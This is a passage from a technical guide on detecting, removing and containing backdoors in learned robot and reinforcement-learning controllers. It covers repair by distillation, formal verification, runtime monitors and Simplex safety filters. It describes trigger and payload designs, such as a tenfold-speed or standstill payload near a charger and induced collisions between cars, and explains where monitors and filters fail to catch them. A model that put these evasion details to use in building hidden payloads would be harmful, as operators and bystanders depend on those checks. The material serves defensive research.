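### Distillation into a new network

In distillation, the buyer trains a new network to imitate the suspect controller on trusted inputs. The new network starts with fresh weights and learns only from the suspect controller's commands, so it can't inherit a component added to the old one. If the trigger is missing from the inputs, the payload never appears in the training examples.

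The shop robot's clone tracked about 5.5% worse than the rule it imitated, which gives an idea of how much accuracy copying can lose. A distilled copy of the clone would probably track a little worse still. The voting method of Christiano and colleagues also uses distillation, which gives the approach some theoretical support, but only for triggers that are rare compared with the flexibility of the network.

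Whether the repair works again depends on the choice of inputs. Recordings of complete working days would include docking at the charger, so the new network would learn to speed up or stop there. Leaving out docking would remove those examples, but the new network would then have nothing to learn from about how to drive near the charger. A buyer can reduce this problem by checking the suspect network's commands before training on them, for example against a speed limit, and replacing the bad ones by hand.

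### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Another approach cleans the controller's inputs and leaves the controller unchanged. Bharti and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for policies trained by reinforcement learning. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that controls mobile phone networks.

It relies on the fact that measurements usually vary together. The defender collects observations from runs without the trigger, subtracts their average μ̂, and uses a standard calculation called singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they vary most. These directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, span the safe subspace. During operation, the wrapper replaces each observation s with

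$$\hat s = \hat\mu + UU^{\top}(s-\hat\mu)$$

and passes ŝ to the unchanged policy. This deletes everything outside the safe subspace. If a trigger consists of a bright patch in a corner of the picture that is otherwise always black, the projection wipes it out.

The method assumes that the whole trigger lies outside the safe subspace. Under this assumption, the total reward under attack, V^π̂, stays close to the best achievable reward V*:

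$$V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}+\epsilon$$

Here L measures how steeply the policy's output can change with its input, γ is the weight given to later rewards, the λᵢ are the variances along the directions discarded after keeping the first k, and ε is the error from using a limited number of clean observations.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can be at most 100. If L is 1 and the discarded variance is 0.0001, the first term alone equals that maximum. A sharp trigger also makes L large, because the command changes abruptly at the trigger's edge.

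Uddin and colleagues report that the projection restored all of the lost reward for four kinds of attack and had a defence success rate of at least 99.5%. But they confined the triggers to the directions that the projection deletes, so the result mostly confirms the algebra. When they let the trigger overlap with normal signals, recovery fell as the overlap grew. An alarm based on the deleted part of the signal dropped to chance, although a more flexible classifier still separated triggered from ordinary observations perfectly.

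The test also gives little evidence about lost clean performance. The policy chose between a normal action and a harmful one, and the normal action was apparently always right. A policy can make that choice correctly with hardly any information, which may be why as few as eight clean samples were enough. According to Uddin and colleagues, Bharti and colleagues' own tests covered two Atari games and one family of attacks.

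Projection would not help the shop robot, because its trigger is a position on the floor, and position is among the things that vary most in ordinary driving. The same applies to triggers such as a mug on a kitchen table or a particular phrase in an instruction. Projection is better suited to injected sensor signals that no normal situation would produce. Even then, the clean runs must not contain the trigger, or it may become part of the safe subspace.

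### Checking a removal, and when to retrain

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't present it to check whether a repair has worked. The buyer can instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the controller, apply the same repair and measure how often the known trigger still works. If none of 30 such backdoors survives, the survival rate for backdoors of that kind is below about 10%, by the zero-failure bound. The result doesn't extend to kinds the buyer hasn't tried.

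Searching for inputs on which the original and repaired controllers disagree most may reveal the trigger, because the repair should have changed the payload more than ordinary behaviour. This search won't find a signature-based trigger, and many disagreements will be harmless. It is also worth running a new trigger search on the repaired controller, though it can miss the same things as the search before the repair.

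None of these checks shows that a controller is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues take the same view of backdoor removal in general in their final report on TrojAI. A repaired controller also needs its own acceptance tests.

Retraining from trusted data is the better choice whenever the buyer can afford it and has a sound source of correct commands. It removes any backdoor in the old weights, including one that no test could find, provided the data, simulator, libraries and random numbers are all independent of the suspect supplier. For a small controller like the shop robot's, retraining is probably easier than a careful repair. The buyer can generate 100,000 new examples from the hand-written rule and train on them, or use the rule itself in place of the network.

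Few buyers of a vision-language-action model can replace everything. They may have to settle for fine-tuning or distillation, which can lower the risk by an unknown amount. They shouldn't then give the repaired model more freedom to move the machine than they would have given the suspect one.

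## Proving bounds on a controller's behaviour

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to prove that a controller never gives certain dangerous commands. This can be done with a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output. It can cover a whole range of inputs in one calculation, while a tester tries one input at a time. For example, if the verifier shows that the commanded wheel speed stays below a limit for every input in the range, no trigger in that range can push it above the limit.

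### Interval bound propagation

In interval bound propagation, the verifier starts with the smallest and largest value of each input and works out limits for every neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints μ′ and half-widths r′:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

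Here |W| is W with its negative entries made positive. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The verifier can apply the ReLU directly to both limits. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the calculation takes only two passes through the network.

Take a made-up controller with d inputs, each between 0 and 1, that gives the command

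$$y = 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2) + 50\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1+\dots+x_d-(d-0.1)\big)$$

The first term is the intended behaviour and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The second is a hidden payload, which is zero unless every input is above 0.9 and their sum exceeds d − 0.1, where d is the number of inputs. These conditions hold in a fraction 0.1^d/d! of the input space. With two inputs the fraction is 0.5%, and about 600 random tests have a 95% chance of triggering the payload. With ten inputs it is about 3·10⁻¹⁷, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about 3,400 years for the same chance. Setting all inputs to their maximum would reveal this payload in one test, but an attacker could place the trigger away from the corners of the input space.

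Interval propagation takes a few lines of arithmetic for either version. The sum of the inputs lies between 0 and d, so the number entering the ReLU lies between −(d − 0.1) and 0.1. The ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, and the hidden term between 0 and 5. Adding the first term gives a range of [−0.5, 5.5], whether there are two inputs or ten. An engineer who expected an output of at most 0.5 can see from this range that something is wrong.

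### Why the bounds loosen, and how to tighten them

The command's true maximum is 5.0, reached when all inputs are 1. The calculated limit is higher because the interval method maximises the two terms separately, setting x₂ to 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

This error can grow with each layer. Suppose one layer calculates the sum and the difference of two numbers, and the next layer does the same with the results. The outputs are twice the original numbers, so their range should double, but the interval method quadruples it because it doesn't track that the sum and the difference came from the same pair. After ten such pairs of layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide. A wide interval on a deep network is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) concede in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust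 Models* that the bound can be quite weak for general networks, and they train networks specifically to keep it tight. A buyer can ask a supplier for such training but can't add it to a finished policy without changing the policy.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs by bounding them with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the number z entering a ReLU lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit h, then

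$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{h\,(z-l)}{h-l}$$

In the example with two inputs, this gives at most 0.05(x₁ + x₂) for the ReLU. The command is then bounded by

$$y \le 0.5\,(x_1-x_2) + 2.5\,(x_1+x_2) = 3x_1+2x_2 \le 5$$

which is exactly the true maximum, because x₂ now has to take the same value in both terms. The same steps also give 5.0 for ten inputs.

Larger networks usually need branching as well. The verifier splits the problem by halving an input's range, or by treating a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately. The ReLU is a straight line in each of those cases, so the approximation error at that neuron disappears. The verifier continues until it has proved the property for every piece or found an input that breaks it. A network with 300 ReLUs could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the method depends on settling most of them early. If the verifier runs out of time, the buyer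 has no proof. This is likely with the signature-based triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues, because a correct verifier can't prove a property that such a trigger breaks and probably won't find the trigger.

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on shared problems. The best tools combined linear relaxation with branching on graphics processors. The table gives the best single tool's result on some of the problem sets. "Disproved" means the tool found an input that breaks the property.

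| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
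| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove bounds on its behaviour. The proofs for VGGNet16 cover changes to particular pictures, from one pixel up to all of them, but not every picture a camera might take. The safety certificates are for tiny networks, but they cover the entire bounded state space, which makes them far more useful to someone who suspects a rare trigger.

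The shop robot's clone is between the collision-avoidance and taxiing networks in size, so current tools may well be able to bound its wheel speeds over the whole shop floor. The competition's new specification format also allows properties that involve several networks, so an engineer could try to prove that a delivered controller's output never differs from a trusted one's by more than a set amount.

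Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues penalised NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, for 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They penalised the winner for one such result and the runner-up, Vibecheck, for none, although Vibecheck's developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Running two independent verifiers is a sensible precaution until tools routinely produce proofs that a simpler program can check.

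### From one command to the closed loop

A limit on each command doesn't show where a series of commands will take the machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate field of research with its own competition, ARCH-COMP. The verifier needs a model of the machine as well as the network. A common form is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \big(F(x_k) + B\,u(x_k) + \epsilon_k\big)\,\delta$$

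where x is the machine's state, F describes its physics, u is the controller's command, B translates commands into motion, ε is a disturbance within given limits and δ is the time step.

The forward reachable set contains every state that the closed-loop system can reach from given starting states. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. If it does contain an unsafe state, the system may still be safe, because the larger set can include states that the system never reaches.

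Simple boxes can give very loose bounds on the shop robot's distance from its goal. Driving straight at the goal, the robot covers 4% of the remaining distance in each step, so if it starts up to 4 m away, it is within 7 cm after 100 steps. A verifier that treats the distance and the command as separate intervals combines the longest distance with the smallest command and the shortest distance with the largest command, which gives a range from −0.16 to 4 m after one step. The range grows by 4% per step and is about 200 m wide after 100 steps.

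Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this problem with their tool CLIPPER. It can express later states as linear functions of the starting state, which preserves the link between distance and command, and it can split the set of states at any time step. They compared it with five other tools on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025. The table shows some of the tools' times in seconds.

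| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not solved | not solved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not solved | not solved |

CLIPPER proved the required property in six of the eight problems where the property holds and calculated reachable sets for the four where it doesn't. CORA, the best of the other tools, solved eight problems in total. Akinwande and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and had to modify two of the other tools, which is a reason for some caution about the exact times. No tool solved the docking problem, which has only four state variables, so even a small closed loop can be too hard for these tools to verify.

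### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Forward reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps, but a certificate can cover unlimited time because it shows that a condition holds for every step from every state in a region. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and smaller after each step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If a verifier proves these properties for a whole region that the machine can't leave, the machine will settle at the goal from anywhere in that region.

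For the shop robot on a straight path, the squared distance e² is a natural choice. With the backdoor's multiplier m, each step changes it by

$$\frac{V(e_{k+1})}{V(e_k)} = (1-0.04\,m)^2$$

With m = 1, the value falls by about 8% per step. With m = 0, it doesn't fall at all, so the proof fails and exposes the standstill payload. With m = 10, it falls by 64% per step, which counts as excellent stability, so the proof doesn't expose the tenfold speed. A proof of a speed limit would expose the tenfold speed but not the standstill, so the buyer needs both proofs.

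A barrier certificate is a function h that separates the states the machine may start in from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

$$h(x)\ge 0 \text{ at every start}, \qquad h(x)<0 \text{ in every unsafe state}, \qquad h(x_k)\ge 0 \Rightarrow h(x_{k+1})\ge 0$$

Together they mean that a machine starting with h ≥ 0 never reaches an unsafe state. Engineers can also use barrier functions as filters that correct commands during operation.

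Developers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. A supplier could deliver this certificate with the controller, and the buyer could independently use a verifier to check it against the conditions, without having to trust the training. In the competition, three tools settled all 12 safety-certificate problems, and half of the certificates were wrong. Only two tools could prove any of the drone's stability properties.

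### Working back from a collision

A backward reachable set contains all the states from which the machine can reach a given dangerous condition within a certain time. A defender can use it to tell how close the machine is to danger before anything looks wrong.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, calculated such sets for a simulated self-driving car on a single-lane ring road. The car's controller had a backdoor that made it accelerate into the car in front when their speeds and the gap between them met a certain condition. The driver of the car in front could bring that condition about just by changing speed. With v for the self-driving car's speed, w for the other car's speed in metres per second and g for the gap in metres, the condition is

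$$g \le (v-w) + 0.5$$

The condition holds at speeds of 4 and 2 metres per second with a gap of 2.2 metres, and in the simulation a collision followed about a second later. With more time, the other driver could bring this about from more states. When the driver started ten seconds ahead, very gentle braking was enough, so an alarm for hard braking would probably miss the manipulation.

To test the sets, Li and colleagues picked 1,000 states from them at random. More than 99% led to the trigger condition when the simulated driver followed the calculated manoeuvre. This is good evidence that the states inside the sets are dangerous, but the test didn't sample states outside them, which a defender also needs to know are safe. The sets are only estimates, because the team replaced the controller's unknown behaviour with a simpler model learned from simulation data. The team suggests training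 the controller to keep traffic outside the sets but leaves this to future work. A defender could already use the sets to choose test cases, or to set a larger minimum gap where the speeds make manipulation easy.

### Proving that a class of triggers is absent

The proofs so far limit what a controller does, whatever the trigger. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, instead try to prove that an image classifier has no trigger of one kind, a small patch that replaces the same pixels in every picture and makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label.

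The verifier takes a few pictures and one possible position for the patch. It lets the pixels in the patch take any value, keeps the others fixed and uses linear relaxation to find which patches could produce the chosen label in each picture. If no single patch could do so in all the pictures, it moves on to the next position. Excluding every position proves that no patch of that size produces the chosen label in all the pictures.

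A real trigger may fail on some pictures, so Pham and Sun add a statistical test. If a patch works on at least 90% of pictures, the probability that it works on all five in a random group is at least 0.9⁵, or 59%. At most 41% of groups would then be free of a working patch. If the verifier clears a much larger share of the groups, the test can reject the existence of such a patch at a chosen error rate. In one example with a 1% error rate, this took between 95 and 188 groups, depending on the label.

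The experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. For 51 networks with ten labels each, the verifier showed in 455 of 510 cases that no patch works on all of the first 100 test pictures. This result is weak by itself, since a patch could still work on 99 of them. The full statistical test was run on six small networks. At the 90% threshold, it cleared all ten labels for three networks and nine for a fourth. The average time per label ranged from half an hour to the ten-hour limit.

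With the threshold at 80%, the method also found working trigger patches for two labels in a network that nobody had backdoored.

The proof's assumptions fit robots badly. The buyer has to know the maximum size of the patch, and the patch must stay at the same place in the image. A digitally inserted pattern or a mark on the lens could stay in place, but a patch on the floor moves through the image as the robot drives. The proof also doesn't cover a trigger that works in only half of all situations, which could still be lethal. For a controller that takes only a handful of bounded measurements, it is better to prove a limit on its commands over the entire range of those measurements, because this requires no assumptions about the trigger's shape or success rate.

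### Where the proofs stop

For a camera, the entire input range contains every possible combination of pixel values. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, and a good controller may well give a bad command on some of them, so the entire range isn't a useful description of the input. The engineer wants to cover every picture the camera could really take, but nobody has a usable formula for that set.

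Verifiers therefore use weaker substitutes. Some proofs allow small changes around recorded pictures. One competition problem, for example, permits camera movements such as 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The aircraft taxiing problem goes further by using an image generator to supply the controller's pictures. The verifier varies the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, within set limits. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within those limits, but it probably doesn't cover an unusual object on the taxiway if the generator's training pictures never showed one.

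The model of the machine can also be wrong. Akinwande and colleagues calculate motion in discrete steps with a simple approximation, so their proofs don't strictly cover what happens between steps. The competition's drone problem uses a small neural network in place of the drone's physics. An engineer can allow for such errors by increasing the disturbance ε, but this also enlarges the reachable set, and the proof may fail. If a worn tyre or a heavy load pushes the real error beyond the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies.

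Rounding causes a smaller problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results. An input very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. The proven bound should leave a margin below the safety limit, and the engineer should check the software version that will run on the machine.

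The hardest part is choosing which property to prove. A correct proof that the PNAct robot always reaches its goal would not reveal the backdoor, but an attempt to prove that it stays out of the hazard zones would fail.

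## Monitors and safety limits during operation

If a proof fails, or can't cover everything a camera might record, the operator can still check the controller while it runs. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects signs that a trigger is active. A safety filter is a separate, simpler component that doesn't have to recognise the trigger, because it overrides any command that would take the machine out of a set of safe states.

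### Scoring each step for drift

BehaviorGuard, the monitor that Yu and colleagues developed, suits policies that choose from a list of actions and give each one a probability. The operator first runs the policy without a trigger and records the average probability μ_k of each action k and its usual spread σ_k. During operation, the program calculates a drift score at every time step t:

$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

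Here p_{t,k} is the current probability of action k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an action normally has a probability of 0.3 with a spread of 0.1. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.8, that action alone adds 12.5 to the score.

BehaviorGuard counts a step as suspicious if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. One in 20 clean steps also exceeds this threshold, so BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five suspicious steps in a row. While the streak lasts, it has a 50% chance of replacing each of the policy's actions with a reference action.

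If each clean step had an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious, five suspicious steps in a row would occur about once in 3.2 million steps (1/0.05⁵). For a robot that computes five commands a second, that is about one false alarm a week. But a robot in an unusual corner of the shop stays there for a while, so its suspicious steps come in clusters. The real false alarm rate will therefore be higher, and the operator has to measure it.

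The rule also delays any correction until four payload commands have taken effect. When the shop robot drives straight at the charger, it enters the trigger square 10 cm from it, and with the tenfold payload it covers 40% of the remaining distance at each step. After four steps it is 1.3 cm from the charger, so BehaviorGuard would act too late to make a difference.

BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. In four Atari games, this gave an AUC above 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered run scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In three contests between simulated robots, BehaviorGuard detected 88% to 92% of triggered runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For these contests, it also needed a measure of how abruptly the distribution of scores changes.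 Without that measure, it detected only 45% to 52%.

BehaviorGuard's corrections restored most of the lost performance. In the game Seaquest, the trigger cut the average score from 1,663 to 141, and the corrections raised it to 1,656. But the reference action is the most common action at the same step number in clean runs, regardless of the current state. That may work in a video game that unfolds much the same way each time. A robot that usually turns left at step 300 shouldn't do so when a shelf is in the way, so a real machine would need a different correction.

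### Does every backdoor leave a trace?

Yu and colleagues also claim that every backdoored policy distorts its action probabilities slightly even on ordinary inputs, because the trigger wouldn't work reliably otherwise. They contradict this elsewhere in the paper by calling the same policy indistinguishable from a clean one on such inputs.

The undetectable backdoor that works like a digital signature is a counterexample. Without a valid signature, its action probabilities are identical to those of the clean model, and so is any score calculated from them. A separate module that does nothing until the trigger appears has the same effect. The shop robot's multiplier differed slightly from 1 outside the trigger square, but only because the attackers trained a network to produce it instead of using a line of ordinary code that returned exactly 1 there.

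The claim is therefore better read as applying to backdoors that an attacker trains into the policy itself. Even with these backdoors, the effect on the drift scores varied in the experiments. TrojDRL made the scores more spread out than in a clean policy, while BackdooRL made them unusually concentrated. A monitor that raises the alarm only at high scores is poorly suited to detecting BackdooRL, which may be why the basic version missed about half of the triggered runs in the robot contests.

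The buyer in this scenario has only the delivered policy, so the clean runs used as a baseline would normally come from that policy, and the monitor would treat any trace of the backdoor on ordinary inputs as normal. This weakens the method as an acceptance test. It matters less during operation, when the payload itself only has to differ from the baseline for the monitor to detect it.

### Uncertainty at each step

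*PolicyGuard* describes a monitor that needs neither the policy's weights nor its action probabilities. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. The developers recorded 20,000 runs in a clean environment and trained the model to predict a run's final reward from its states and actions. The uncertainty is low for a step that resembles the recorded ones and high for one that doesn't. In the simplest case, with a single reference step at distance r from the current one, it is

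$$U = 1 - e^{-r^2/\gamma^2}$$

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An identical step has an uncertainty of 0, and one at twice the distance γ has 0.98.

The model needs complete runs as input, but a monitor has to work before the run is over. The program therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded runs (about 64 were enough), calculates the current step's uncertainty for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

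The monitor's average AUC was 0.856 for patch triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves in four robot contests. Against a newer attack called Q-Inception, it detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary steps. At five commands a second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds. If the operator waited for five alarms in a row and the steps were independent, false alarms would come about once every five and a half hours, but a run of five triggered steps would be detected only about a quarter of the time.

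The tests used only the first four steps after the trigger. In these games, a policy usually has to misbehave for at least seven to ten steps in a row before it loses, so an alarm within four steps leaves some time to intervene. There may be less time to intervene when a machine is moving fast near people.

PolicyGuard was much better than several older detectors at recognising a separate module. In one series of tests, an if-statement switched from the clean policy to a second, failing policy when the trigger appeared. The AUC of STRIP, a detector adapted from image classifiers, fell from 0.900 to 0.482, and that of PolicyCleanse fell from 0.718 to 0.503. PolicyGuard scored 0.868 with patch triggers and 0.878 with opponent moves. A module that leaves no trace beforehand can therefore still be detected through its payload.

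The paper also offers a proof that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average. But the proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the model's reference points than ordinary steps, and a buyer would mostly want to know whether that is true. An attacker can try to break this assumption by choosing a payload that looks normal. When the developers tried this with trained backdoors, the policy either failed to learn the payload or lost much of its ordinary performance, and its uncertainty rose well above normal. An attacker who used a separate module instead might avoid this trade-off, because the module doesn't have to learn anything.

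### Activity inside the network

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, examined the agent's neuron activations instead of its actions. Their simulated agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava squares, whose positions change from run to run. The trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, and the payload makes the agent walk into the lava.

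One detector flags an episode when more than a set number of 64 neurons in the policy leave their normal range of activity, which was recorded over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. With ranges from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, it detected 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

These figures are for the best of 720 combinations of range and limit, chosen by their results on episodes with the trigger. A defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't choose the setting this way and would probably get somewhat worse results. The detector also classifies whole episodes, and Vyas and colleagues don't report how early the alarm comes. If it comes after the agent has entered the lava, it is too late to prevent the failure and is useful only for investigating it.

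The same paper shows why a monitor shouldn't depend on the trigger looking strange. In tests on Breakout, the projection method of Bharti and colleagues removed a trigger that was a white square in a corner of the screen, but not one that was a missing tile in the wall. Tiles disappear all the time during play, so the projection treats the gap as normal.

Activation monitoring would probably miss the shop robot's backdoor if it covered only the main network, because the payload comes from the module beside it. The operator would have to know that the module exists and monitor its neurons too.

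| Monitor | What it checks | Triggered cases detected | False alarms | Earliest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Action probabilities | 88–92% of runs | 1% of runs | Fifth suspicious step |
| *PolicyGuard* | State and action | 75–80% of steps | About 10% of steps | Same step |
| Vyas and colleagues | Neuron activity | 92% of episodes | 3% of episodes | Not reported |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per run means far fewer false alarms than a rate of 1% per step. All three monitors were tested only in games and simulations, and all need clean runs from conditions similar to those the system will operate in.

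A payload can also be an ordinary action at the wrong moment. The shop robot stands still at the charger every day, but the standstill payload stops it about 9 cm short, where the original rule would command a speed of less than 2 cm per second. No single step looks unusual, but after a short while the robot's failure to reach the charger does.

### The Simplex architecture

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the machine can do something safer in response. The Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for mobile robots, makes this possible with three components. A high-performance controller does the normal work, and can be a neural network of any complexity with no guarantees about its behaviour. A backup controller may be slower or clumsier, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module checks the machine's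 state and the proposed command at each step, and switches to the backup if the command would be unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating the learned controller's capability from its authority.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the backup can avoid every forbidden state indefinitely.

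Engineers can calculate this set in advance, for example with the certificates and reachable sets that verifiers use. For a complicated machine, the decision module can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a known safe state, such as standing still, the learned controller may continue. Simulating the manoeuvre is easier than calculating the whole set, but an inaccurate model of the machine makes long predictions unreliable.

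The engineers must also decide when to return control to the neural network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. Their own version can return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation. An immediate return is risky if a backdoor caused the switch, because the trigger may still be present and the two controllers could alternate rapidly. A latch that keeps the backup in control until someone has examined the recordings is safer but increases downtime. Retraining also changes the neural network after it has been approved.

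The backup doesn't always have to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

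### Barrier functions and a braking limit

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, like a car whose only safety intervention is to brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function h, which like a barrier certificate is negative only outside the safe set, allows smaller corrections. At each step, the filter picks the command u closest to the learned controller's command u_des that satisfies

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

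Here γ is a filter setting, unrelated to the uncertainty formula above. With γ = 1, the filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set. A smaller value limits how fast the machine may approach the edge, so corrections start earlier and are gentler.

For the shop robot, a useful barrier function compares the clear floor ahead, d, with the distance the robot needs to stop. If the filter allows a speed v, the robot may drive at that speed for a whole control period T before the filter can react, and then brake with deceleration a. It stays safe if

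$$h = d - vT - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le -aT+\sqrt{a^2T^2+2ad}$$

With 1 m of clear floor, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a control period of 0.2 seconds, the limit is

$$v \le -0.4+\sqrt{0.16+4} \approx 1.64\ \text{m/s}$$

Suppose the robot is 2.5 m from its goal and a trolley stands 1 m ahead. The original rule commands 0.5 m/s, which the filter passes unchanged. A payload that multiplies the command by ten would raise it to 5 m/s, and the robot would cover the metre within a single control period. The filter cuts the command to 1.64 m/s and lowers the limit as the trolley gets closer, so the robot stops in time. However, 1.64 m/s is still more than three times the speed the original rule commands.

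The speed limit is safe only if the values used to calculate it are accurate. If a heavy load halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the correct limit is 1.23 m/s. A filter that still allows 1.64 m/s would let the robot hit the trolley at about 1.2 m/s. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the limit falls from 1.64 to about 0.63 m/s, even without the heavy load.

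The published payload acts only near the charger, where the braking limit would not restrict it. Ten centimetres from the charger, the payload commands 0.2 m/s, and the filter allows up to 0.35 m/s because the robot could still stop in time. If 0.2 m/s is too fast for a place where people reach down to clean the contacts, the engineer needs a separate limit. A cap of 0.05 m/s inside the square would block the payload without affecting normal docking, which never exceeds about 0.03 m/s.

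### The standstill passes

The filter lets the other payload through everywhere, because a speed of zero never breaks the braking condition. Even a permanently stopped robot counts as safe. Putting safety ahead of uptime is right in most shops, but the filter does not protect against sabotage meant to put the robots out of service.

A progress check can cover this gap. On a straight path, the original rule halves the remaining distance about every 3.4 seconds. The operator could set an alarm for any robot that has an open task and hasn't halved its remaining distance within ten seconds, unless it is within a centimetre of its target. Customers standing in the aisle would also set off the alarm, so a message to staff is a better response than an automatic shutdown.

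The filter also lets through any other harm its designers left out, such as a robot arm slowly moving a knife towards the middle of a table.

### What makes a filter count

Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a filter works regardless of the learned controller's structure, so engineers don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. This is a major advantage over test records, which lose value with each update. Hobbs and colleagues add that the filter is meant to increase confidence in safety, but that some confidence in the controller is still needed. For a buyer who suspects a backdoor, these advantages depend on the filter being independent in several respects.

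A safety filter needs a measurement of danger that is independent of the controller. Suppose the filter gets the clear distance from the same camera network as the controller, and a backdoor makes that network miss a trolley. If the network reports 5 m of free floor when there is only 1 m, the filter allows a speed of 4.1 m/s. A laser scanner wired directly to the filter would avoid this, provided that it can detect the obstacles that matter.

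The filter's software should run on a separate processor and be the last thing to change a command before it reaches the motors. In the scenario of Younesi and colleagues, a compromised update adds a module. If that update can also change the filter, or insert a multiplier after it, the filter gives no protection. The filter therefore needs a different supplier from the controller, its own signing key and its own update process. Buying both from one company may be acceptable for guarding against accidental faults, but it protects poorly against sabotage by that company.

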